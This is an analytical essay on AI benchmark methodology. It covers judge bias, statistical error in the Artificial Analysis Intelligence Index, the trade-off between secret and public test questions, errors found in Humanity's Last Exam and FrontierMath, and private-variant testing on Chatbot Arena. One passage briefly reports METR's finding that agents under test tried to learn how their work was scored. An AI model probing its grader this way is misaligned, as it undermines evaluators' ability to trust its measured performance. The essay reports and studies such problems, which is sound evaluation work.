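Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI judges favour their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), three of ten judges gave their own work significantly higher scores in a raw comparison, and two gave it significantly lower ones. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, held each answer fixed, much as Awuni and colleagues did, and found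 that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Artificial Analysis hides the names from the GDP.pdf judge, which is sensible but probably does little to reduce the bias.

The evidence therefore supports a real bias, usually of a few points, that varies a lot between judges and tasks.

### How far does a panel help?

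AA-Briefcase uses one panel of judges for rubrics (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and a newer one for pairwise grading (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Grading rotates among the judges instead of combining their votes, and the same judge grades a given rubric item for every model.

This arrangement reduces the effect of a judge's favouritism. Suppose a judge raises its own model family's chance of winning an even comparison by 6.7 percentage points, the average that Awuni and colleagues found. If that judge decided every comparison, the family would gain about 47 Elo points. If it decides a third of them, the gain falls to 2.2 percentage points, or about 16 Elo points, which adds 0.12 points on the Intelligence Index.

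Claude, GPT and Gemini models also each have a judge from their own company on the panel, so much of the bias cancels when they are compared with one another. Models from DeepSeek or Meta have no such judge and could be at a small disadvantage. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, used smaller judges from the same three companies and measured their self-preference directly. The self-preference was small but came mostly from the Google judge, so biases will not always cancel completely.

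A panel does much less about mistakes that all the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and checked them against the majority of 100 human annotators. The formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli found r = 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94% by majority vote. With the same correlation, a panel of three would be worth 1.7 votes. AA-Briefcase does not get even that benefit on a single check, because only one judge decides it.

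*CoEval* (2026) reports that a judging panel's mix of model families matters more than its size. Pombal and colleagues found that the judges' quality mattered most and their variety somewhat less.

The four tests with an OpenAI model as the only judge look more worrying than AA-Briefcase, but the risk varies among the four. On HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, the judge compares each answer with a known one, which leaves little room for favouritism. GDP.pdf and FrontierCode, which together make up 20% of the index, require more judgment, although FrontierCode also uses automatic tests.

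The results do not suggest a large advantage for OpenAI. When version 5 of the index came out, OpenAI led none of the four tests. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on three and Meta's Muse Wonder Full first on GDP.pdf. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, which use no model judges. This does not rule out a bias toward OpenAI, but correcting such a bias would widen Opus 5.5's narrow overall lead over Astra.

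### Which version of the model?

Reasoning effort can change a score far more than the grader does. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum, a difference of 23 points. Its lead over the best Google model was eight points. The difference between low and maximum effort is 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

A ranking at maximum effort shows which model is best when cost does not matter, but the order can be very different for a buyer with a budget. Opus 5.5, which leads the ranking, costs $10.04 per task at maximum effort and $0.98 at low effort. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 at maximum effort and scores 55, so at roughly a dollar a task it is 20 points ahead of Opus 5.5. Because a model's score varies with effort, a fair comparison needs either the scores across all effort levels or a stated price.

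A score listed under one model's name may also come from several models. Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reportedly complained in June 2026 that closed services can route requests between models or fall back to another one, so a ranking may not compare single models. One reply is that an index measures services because customers buy services.

Claude Fable 5, released that month, shows what is at stake. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted the answers that Claude Opus 4.8 gave when Fable 5's safety filters intervened, on about 8% of tasks, and put Fable 5 first with 64.9, nearly five points ahead of any other company's model. If Opus 4.8 got about 60% of those tasks right, counting them as failures would have cost Fable 5 roughly five points and perhaps the lead. (The estimate is rough because tasks have different weights.)

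The evaluator Vals AI published both kinds of score. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's overall result, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But its score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank on that test fell from second to 94th. Both scores are valid, but they apply to different users. A biologist who uses the service without the fallback gets something like the lower score, while a lawyer may never notice the filters.

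Open-weight models have the same problem, since most customers use them through a company that runs them. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 37% on a test of calling software tools when the company ran it itself, but only 22% through some providers. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a study from the software company Iterate.ai, reports that the same weights scored 26 out of 100 on a set of office tasks through one provider and 62 through another. The first provider accepted only four images per request, while some tasks needed thirteen. The second cut off long answers at an eighth of its advertised limit.

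If a model's weights are open, evaluators can run the model themselves and find out how much of a bad score comes from the provider. Nobody outside the developer can do this with a closed model, and Stenstrom and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot get a score for a closed model alone.

The reply to Delangue is therefore right, but it means that evaluators need to report a service's score with a date, an effort level and a note on substitutes. Artificial Analysis includes the effort level and fallback in its labels. The score can still go out of date, because Anthropic can adjust its filters at any time without changing the model name.

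### How much is chance?

Only 40 CritPt problems count toward the index, and GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on them. Artificial Analysis ran each problem five times, but for most purposes those 200 attempts are not as good as 200 different problems.

Chance affects a score in two ways. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, but averaging repeated attempts evens this out. The 40 problems may also happen to suit the model better than another 40 would have, and repeating the same problems doesn't correct for that.

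Suppose Astra always solves 72% of such problems and never solves the rest. The five attempts at each problem then give the same result, and the standard error is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 40) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points.

At the opposite extreme, Astra has a 72% chance of solving each problem. All 200 attempts are then informative, and the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200), or about 3 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two extremes. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it could be as wide as 58% to 86%.

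Most readers treat CritPt as a measure of ability in physics, so the error from choosing these particular 40 problems matters to them. Someone who cares only about these 40 problems can ignore it.

Comparing two models on the same problems narrows the error. If the 40 happen to be unusually hard, both models lose points, and the difference between them changes less than either score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, 11 points below Astra. Had the models taken separate tests of 40 problems, the standard error of the difference could have been as large as

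√((0.72 × 0.28 + 0.61 × 0.39) / 40) = 10.5 points.

If the two systems' results on the same problems have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap between them drops to 7.4 points. An 11-point gap is then about one and a half standard errors, which suggests that Astra is better at these problems but does not establish it. The 0.5 is only an example, since calculating the real correlation requires the results for each problem. Stenstrom and colleagues compared two ways of serving one model on the same 128 tasks and found a difference of 5.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 10.6. They sort systems into statistically distinguishable groups instead of ranking each one.

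### The intervals that Artificial Analysis publishes

Artificial Analysis gives margins of error for its Elo ratings, including those for AA-Briefcase, and 95% intervals for its rankings of image and video models, which are based on people's votes. For GDPval-AA, the office test it dropped from the index in October, it uses a "sandwich estimator", a method that stays valid when the statistical model behind the ratings is not exactly right. But the announcement of version 5 of the index includes no interval for any model's total score, whereas Epoch AI does give intervals for its own index.

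Artificial Analysis does publish intervals for its comparison of providers. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, it calculates them from the variation between repeats. One of the three tests has only 25 questions, and the company recently raised the number of repeats from 10 to 25 to narrow the interval. This method works for checking whether a provider is running a model properly, since both sides use the same model and questions. It would make the intervals too narrow for comparing different models' general ability, because it doesn't account for the choice of questions.

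An outsider can estimate the missing interval for the Intelligence Index. The table uses the best score on each test at the time version 5 came out and assumes that repeating a test does not reduce the error, so the errors shown are upper limits.

| Test | Tasks | Best score | Largest standard error | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 72% | 7.1 points | 0.71 |
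| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 67% | 5.8 points | 0.58 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 63% | 5.8 points | 0.87 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 33% | 4.7 points | 0.24 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 46% | 4.3 points | 0.65 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 78% | 1.6 points | 0.08 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 68% | 1.5 points | 0.15 |

Errors on separate tests partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives the index a standard error of about 1.5 points, to which AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience probably add little. The standard error of the difference between two models is also about 1.5 points if their results have a correlation of 0.5, and about 2 points if they are uncorrelated. A lead of roughly three or four points is therefore enough to be confident that one model is better, and somewhat less may be enough where repeated runs have removed some of the error.

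By this measure, chance could easily explain the one-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. Artificial Analysis seems to accept this reasoning, since it described scores of 61 and 60 in July as "effectively tied". The gap of about three points between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol is borderline. Chance is very unlikely to explain the eight-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon or the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

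Most gaps of a few points on the individual tests are even weaker evidence. Opus 5.5 led Astra by four points on FrontierCode and trailed by four on Terminal-Bench-Science, and each gap is smaller than the largest standard error for its test. Opus 5.5's four-point lead on HLE-Diamond is much more likely to be real, because that test has 1,000 questions.

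## Should test questions be kept secret?

Artificial Analysis has hidden a growing share of its Intelligence Index to stop developers from gaming it. In June 2026, tests with private questions, answers or graders carried 20% of the weight. Artificial Analysis raised that share to 40% in September and to 60% in October, when it released version 5.

The announcement of version 5 does not list the tests behind the 60%, but a reader can work them out from the weights. Artificial Analysis calls FrontierCode and CritPt private, and in September it described AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience as held-out. These four tests carry 55% of the weight. The other 5% must come from AutomationBench-AA or GDP.pdf, the only two tests weighted at 5%. Surge AI has published GDP.pdf, so the fifth test is almost certainly AutomationBench-AA. That leaves HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and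 GDP.pdf outside the private share.

### The case for secrecy

Contamination can decide a close ranking. Suppose a model can solve half of the questions on a test, but its training data contained the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% instead of 50%. If the test makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, those 10 extra points raise the model's index score by 1.5 points, which is more than the published gap between first and second place.

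Test questions can end up in training data without any intent to cheat, because developers train models on trillions of words from the web, where people discuss public test questions. Wohnig and colleagues cite checks that found an overlap of more than 45% on question-answering benchmarks. In another check, GPT-4 could supply hidden answers from the general-knowledge test MMLU 57% of the time, well above chance. Contamination can also change how models rank, because developers use different data and filter it with different care, so some models benefit more than others.

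A developer can also tune a model to a public test without training on any of its questions. The developer can buy thousands of similar exercises, or try several candidate models on the test and release the one that scores best. Both methods raise the score more than the model's general ability, and outsiders cannot detect either. A private test set makes this much harder because the developer cannot measure its progress on the test whenever it likes.

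Publication is also irreversible, and good questions are expensive to replace. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how well a question separates the best models as

discriminating power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and φ is largest when the two are equal. The variable z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. At z = 1 even a perfectly pitched question is useless. As models improve, replacements have to be harder, and fewer people can write them. On micro1, a platform that hires professionals to train and test AI, the pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter.

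### The case for openness

Wohnig and colleagues object that the evaluator alone controls who may take a private test, when the questions change and how to score the answers. Outsiders can't check the answer key for errors or judge whether the questions matter to them. A law firm reading the AA-Briefcase ranking, for example, would want to know how many of the 91 tasks resemble legal work. Outsiders also can't rerun the test to check a score that looks odd.

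Secrecy can also be unfair, because any developer that does see the questions has an advantage that others can't match and readers may not know about. OpenAI, for example, paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has exclusive access to much of it. With a public test, everyone can at least assume that it may be contaminated and discount the scores.

Even when a question is secret, a model may answer it with help from published work. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

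The most practical argument for openness is that hard tests contain many mistakes. Two of the best-known tests, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, had far more mistakes than most of their users probably suspected.

### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test of the same name for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI. The two organisations made its 2,500 questions public, and outside reviewers soon reported ambiguous questions and wrong answers.

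In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on the test. Subject experts first judged whether each question was well posed and its official answer correct. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, which showed where their answers differed from the official one. In-house experts made the final decision. If a question looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between or combined them.

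| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 | 27% |
| Corrected | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 46% includes problems other than wrong answers. Some corrections clarified an ambiguous question, and ten of the 19 kinds of error the team recorded concern the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score.

The effect on scores better indicates how many errors mattered. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average from the revision, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the text or the official answer had been wrong. If both scores cover the same set of questions and the whole gain came from the faulty ones, those made up about a quarter of the test (8.5 / 35, using the midpoints of the ranges).

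There is reason to be careful with these figures, because models helped find the errors and suggest corrections. The new answers may therefore lean toward what models tend to say, which alone would raise scores. Zhai and colleagues say that model output never replaced the experts' judgment. Sceptics can check the changes themselves, since the team released the questions with a record of what was changed. They also labelled each uncertain question with the kind of expertise needed to settle it.

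The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have produced their own revision, HLE-Diamond, which is split evenly between knowledge and reasoning questions.

### Errors in FrontierMath

Epoch AI had published only 12 of FrontierMath's 350 problems, so outsiders depended on Epoch AI to find the errors. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. The number rose after people checked the results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, published on 12 June, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, a total of 147, or 42%.

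The errors hid how good the models had become. Tiers 1–3, the main part of the test, had 300 problems, and 128 of them were flawed. If a model could not get credit for any of those, even a perfect one would have scored only 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record there with 50%, which seemed to mean that the best model still failed half of the problems. It may in fact have been close to the highest score possible. (The true ceiling was probably somewhat above 57%, because a model can sometimes guess what a faulty problem was meant to ask.)

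Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose in the corrected version, while the ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest part. The errors therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but anyone who used the scores to judge how much mathematics AI could do was badly misled.

Epoch AI had made smaller corrections before. In January 2026, its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded that the grading program had mishandled one Tier 4 problem and that another was wrongly stated. One of the public problems also contained a mistake, and several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written. Much earlier, a second review of 35 problems had found only two wrong answers, according to systems-analysis.ru, a wiki. At the later error rate, about 15 problems in a sample that size would be flawed,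 so the reviewers probably missed most of them.

Publishing the questions did not make repairs much faster. Humanity's Last Exam appeared in January 2025, and the full audit came 13 months later. Epoch AI finished Tiers 1–3 in February 2025 and announced the errors a little over 14 months later. But outsiders began publishing warnings about Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 without needing the organisers' permission, and anyone can now dispute its corrections. Epoch AI deserves credit for looking for its own mistakes and publishing an embarrassing number, though nobody else could have looked, except perhaps OpenAI. Outsiders also can't check whether the 326 remaining private problems are now correct.

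Private tests in the Intelligence Index could have similar problems. Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous or wrong questions in AA-Omniscience for version 5, and CritPt's developers revised their test too. The announcement does not give the number of errors they found.

### Does the open-weights gap reveal contamination?

In version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, which gave private tests a much larger share of the score, the gap was 12 points. That figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights; the best models with released weights were 26 points behind. The wider gap may mean that makers of open-weight models had been training on public tests, but it doesn't prove this.

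If that were the main reason, the gap should be wider on private tests than on public ones. Instead, it is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both outside the private share. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Kimi by 68% to 37% on HLE-Diamond, which adds 3.1 points to the index gap, and by 59% to 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which adds 3.8. These two tests account for a quarter of the index's weight but more than half of the 12-point gap. On CritPt, which is private, Opus 5.5 led by only 16 percentage points, which adds 1.6 points to the index gap.

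The coding results fit the suspicion better. Kimi had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is not part of the private share. On FrontierCode, which is private, no open-weight model scored above 28%, while Opus 5.5 scored 46%. But the two tests measure different things. Kimi may be better at command-line jobs than at changing existing software, and FrontierCode gives no credit for a change that fails any essential check.

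Contamination could also favor closed models. If their makers had trained them on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which have been public since 2025, the models would lead on HLE-Diamond for that reason. The scores alone can't show whose training data contained the questions.

The tests also changed at the same time, so the open-weight models may have lost ground because the new tasks are harder for them. Artificial Analysis could check this by comparing Opus 5.5 and Kimi on the four tests it left unchanged. If the gap on those four is about the same in both versions, the change of tests explains why the open-weight models lost ground.

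That would still not show whether contamination played a part. To find out, an evaluator would have to write one pool of questions, split it at random, publish one half and keep the other. It would then test models trained after the publication date on both halves:

extra contamination = (public − private score, open-weight model) − (public − private score, closed model).

Suppose an open-weight model scores 60% on the public half and 50% on the private half, while a closed model scores 62% and 60%. The gap is 10 points for the first model and 2 for the second. This suggests that 8 points of the first model's public score come from contamination or tuning, because a difference in difficulty between the halves would affect both models and mostly cancel out.

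Artificial Analysis has nearly the right materials to test whether publishing questions raises scores. With version 5 it released a new public sample of AA-Omniscience, adjusted so that accuracy and hallucination rates match those on the private questions. Because of that adjustment, comparing the two sets can't show much about the models the company used for the matching. It may show more about later models that do better on the public sample than on the private questions. But with 500 public questions, a model that answers half of them correctly has a standard error of 2.2 points on those alone, so an advantage of less than about five points could be chance.

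Until someone publishes such a comparison, the jump from 3 points to 12 is weak evidence of contamination. The results on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science count against contamination as the main explanation.

### Where the questions go during a test

To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers. The developer does not receive the official answers, but it could keep the questions and pay experts to solve them. The score of the first model that a company submits to a new private test is therefore the least likely to be inflated in this way. By the time the company's next model is tested, it may have had the questions for months.

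Some evaluators try to stop developers and hosting companies from keeping their questions. Stenstrom and colleagues, who tested models on office tasks, used only services that had data collection turned off and were eligible for zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider agrees not to store prompts. This is sensible, but evaluators have to trust the provider because they cannot inspect its servers to confirm that it has not kept the prompts.

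An evaluator can test an open-weight model without going through its developer. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath through the American hosting company Fireworks "for data security", after confirming on public benchmarks that the model did equally well on Fireworks. But the service failed so often that Epoch AI scored a random sample of 100 problems instead of the usual 290, which makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

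Practical problems can also lead an evaluator to take more risk with secret questions. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes how GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out in Epoch AI's test software, so Epoch AI ran it by hand on the ordinary ChatGPT website. OpenAI already had 28 of the 48 problems in the run, and Epoch AI had been withholding the other 20. The run gave OpenAI a chance to see those 20, though there is no evidence that it kept or used them.

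In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that models may also look for the answers themselves. It had found that agents under test tried to learn how their work was scored.

Keeping a test set private protects it well from the public and from developers whose models have never taken the test, but much less well from the companies at the top of the ranking.

### Compromises between secrecy and checking

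The easiest compromise is to publish a sample of the questions and keep the rest private. Readers can then see what kind of question the test contains, and on Epoch AI's website they can read a model's complete attempts at the public FrontierMath problems. That is enough to catch a confusing prompt or a harness that cuts models off too early. Readers cannot infer much about errors in the private questions unless the evaluator picked the sample at random, because a sample of the best questions makes the whole test look better than it is.

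Publishing the questions but withholding the answers allows more outside checking than keeping both secret. Anyone can read the questions, spot ambiguities and decide whether the subject matters to them. An expert can solve a question and ask the evaluator to compare answers. But this method gives weaker protection against training on the test, because a developer can have its own experts solve the questions and train on the results. It works best when answers are very hard to produce, as in research-level physics, and works badly for factual questions that anyone can look up.

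An evaluator can also withhold part of the test, called a holdout set, from a party that has seen the rest. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the original Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI holds back the other 53. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. Because the holdout set is so small, the standard error of that difference is about 7.6 points, and the 10-point gap could easily be chance. The gap would have to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance, so a holdout set this small can expose crude cheating but not a modest advantage.

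Another weakness is that the withheld problems may be easier, as the Tier 4 results suggest. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has and 55% of those it does not have, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% and 50%. Epoch AI says that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant, but training on the questions would have produced the opposite pattern. If the withheld problems are easier, that could hide a real advantage on the problems OpenAI has. Epoch AI could measure the difference in difficulty by testing a model from another developer, such as Anthropic or Google, that has seen neither group.

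Another option is to publish the questions later. Wohnig and colleagues propose retiring a fixed share of a test in each round and releasing the retired questions, so that anyone can check past scores. LiveBench, which refreshes its questions monthly, already publishes them after use. But with this approach, readers learn about errors only after they have relied on the score, and the evaluator needs a steady supply of new questions. The delay need not be long, since an evaluator that replaces its tests as quickly as Artificial Analysis does could release a lot of material within a year. There is also little reason to keep questions secret once Artificial Analysis has dropped them because the best models all get them right.

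Outside auditors could find errors while a test is still in use. The evaluator would let a few experts read the questions and answers under a confidentiality agreement, and the experts would publish their findings without the questions. They could check the official answers, look for questions that favour one developer, and rerun part of the test. They would not need to read many questions. If 42% of a test's questions are flawed and an auditor recognises only half of the flawed ones, an auditor who reads 20 random questions has a 99% chance (1 − 0.79²⁰) of finding at least one flaw. The auditors would need to be skilled, as the early review of FrontierMath suggests, and must not work for a company in the ranking. Every additional reader also makes a leak slightly more likely.

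Cryptographic commitments address a different worry, that the evaluator might change the questions or answers after seeing the results. The evaluator runs each question and its answer through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and publishes the codes before the test. Nobody can recover a long text from its code, but anyone who later receives the text can recompute the code and check whether it matches. If a question or its answer is short enough to guess, the evaluator has to add random characters before hashing it, or outsiders could try possibilities until one matches.

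Wohnig and colleagues propose that the evaluator later reveal a random selection of the questions. If the evaluator had altered 5% of the questions, revealing 50 would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of exposing at least one change. Someone else has to control the random selection, or the evaluator could avoid the altered questions. Commitments also don't guarantee quality. If Epoch AI had committed to all 350 FrontierMath problems on the first day, 147 of them would still have been flawed.

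Mathematics tests can avoid the problem almost entirely by using unsolved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, published a test of 68 problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so there is no answer key that could leak or be wrong. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and four other systems solved none. However, the published literature may contain most of a solution, and a problem can't be reused once someone publishes a proof. The approach also doesn't work in fields where no program can check the answer, such as legal advice or office work.

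For another collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI keeps the answer-checking programs private but sells access to them, according to its *FrontierMath*. It promises to offer everyone the same terms, with no exclusive access. This is fairer than giving one company a private copy, though a small research group may not be able to afford access.

### Open procedures and secret questions

Esposito and Zhang argue that evaluators should be transparent about their procedures and keep the questions in current use secret. They would have an evaluator disclose who governs the test, how it produces the questions and selects the experts who write them, how it looks for contamination, and when it retires questions that have become too easy. Their formal model describes how valid a test will be in the next period:

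next period's validity = (1 − depreciation) × current validity + renewal.

Under the model, evaluators should publish their procedures but keep their test questions secret. Developers can train on published questions, which makes a benchmark lose its value faster. Publishing procedures makes the evaluator more accountable, which helps renew that value.

That conclusion follows from the assumptions, but one of them is doubtful. In the model, the only effect of publishing questions is to help developers train on them. Esposito and Zhang mention that publication may also make results easier to reproduce, but their equations leave out this benefit and the possibility that outsiders might find errors. The errors in Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath make this a large omission. Epoch AI had published its prompt, its code, a log of changes and a statement about its funding, but readers could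 not have learned from these that 42% of the problems contained errors.

Publishing a test's procedures is still very useful when its questions are secret. Stenstrom and colleagues keep their 128 tasks sealed but have released their algorithms, the exact demands that each request makes on a provider, and sample data for testing the software. Another team can use these to build a similar test or challenge the method of the original. Stenstrom and colleagues also reported that four of their seven groups of tasks no longer separate the leading systems well, which readers could not have learned from a single total score. But they acknowledge that outsiders cannot disprove a score from a private test.

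The case for secrecy is stronger than the case for disclosure while questions are in use, because a public question can lose its value within one training run and cannot be made private again. It is much weaker for retired questions, and it does not justify excluding every independent expert. An evaluator could publish its procedures, release old questions and let a few outsiders audit a random sample of current ones with very little loss of protection. This would give readers some evidence that the secret test's answer key is correct.

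## Did Chatbot Arena's testing rules favour large companies?

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write new questions every day, so the site has no secret ones. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. It later became LMArena and then Arena, a company that sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks. Arena says the site had received more than three million votes by May 2025.

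In April 2025, Meta drew criticism for reaching second place on Chatbot Arena with a version of its Llama 4 model that it had not released. Later that month, researchers from a rival developer and several universities accused Arena of letting a few large companies test many unreleased models and publish only the best result.

### From votes to an Arena score

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for rating players who meet in pairs. It finds the set of scores that best explains all the recorded votes. The scores predict how often one model should beat another:

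probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400)).

If model A has a score of 1250 and model B has 1200, A should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) = 57% of the votes between them. A 10-point lead means a win rate of only 51.4%, so small gaps matter little to a user.

When a model faces opponents of similar strength, the standard error of its score is roughly 347 / √votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. Arena accounts for this uncertainty by letting models share a rank when their confidence intervals overlap.

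The formula can compare two models that have never been matched directly. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, it predicts that A would beat C. This works only if the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs and a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other. A company can break the first condition by testing several models and keeping only the luckiest result. The formula cannot correct for this because its data doesn't include the discarded results.

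### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for the Maverick model. That was slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Users soon noticed that the model on Arena differed from the one they could download.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's "battles" (comparisons between two models) and promised to update its rules. It also tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) cautioned that the score differences between models were often marginal.

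Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Meta's score came from a different version of the model than the one it released, which is a simpler fault than choosing the best of many results. But the episode also showed how much a developer could gain by tuning a model to what Arena's voters prefer.

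### Dozens of unreleased models

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also looked for private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model that a developer tests under an anonymous label before launch. Between January and March 2025, they used software to enter 5,864 battles on Arena and ask the models who had made them.

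"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta tested 27 private model variants in the run-up to Llama 4, while Google tested ten, Amazon seven and the start-up Reka one. Meta tested 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding.

Asking a model who made it is an imperfect way to identify its developer. Several of Arena's own experimental systems, which pass requests on to other companies' models, called themselves ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 variants attributed to Meta were labelled from four answers or fewer, and the other 20 from at least eight each. Even without those seven, Meta very probably tested at least twice as many variants as Google on the main leaderboard. The count could also be too low, since it draws on only a small sample of battles. Arena did not dispute the count in its reply.

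Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Others come from universities and from the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models there. The paper discloses that the study grew out of a complaint by Cohere. In November 2024, Cohere asked Arena why its Aya Expanse model was appearing in so few battles, and learned during those discussions that some companies were privately testing several variants.

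This interest is a reason to be careful with the paper's harsher language, such as its claim of "coordination among a handful of providers". It matters less for the counts, which others could have checked on the site at the time. Cohere's position also gave the researchers evidence that a university group could not have collected, including hundreds of thousands of prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models.

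### Were the rules public and equal?

Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. Arena said large companies submit more because they develop more models. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

The first part of this reply is only a partial answer, because in the same statement Arena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that every provider could test multiple variants. A developer who read the earlier policy could therefore have learned that private tests existed, but not that it could run 27 of them.

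Cohere's nine tests are weak evidence of equal access. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested a private variant before 2025, and that it submitted four private variants for their study to measure the advantage of private testing. They also found no private variants from university laboratories.

However, they report no case of Arena refusing a request. Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* quotes Arena as saying that it had "always tried to honor all the evaluation requests" within its capacity. The evidence supports the claim that some companies knew more about the rules and used them more than others, but it does not establish that Arena deliberately reserved the tests for favoured companies.

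Applying the same rules to every company would still help large ones more, because a small laboratory that can afford to train only two candidate models gains little from permission to test 27.

### How much does choosing the best variant help?

The size of the advantage depends on why the variants get different scores. If they are equally good, the highest score is due to luck. If some are better than others, testing them also helps the company find a better model.

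Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose variants have an average true score of 1200. Testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena was replying to an earlier figure of 100 points, and one summary in the revised paper still gives 100 points for ten variants.

Arena objected in its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen themselves. A wider curve produces a higher maximum. Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants, starting from real votes, and reported a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

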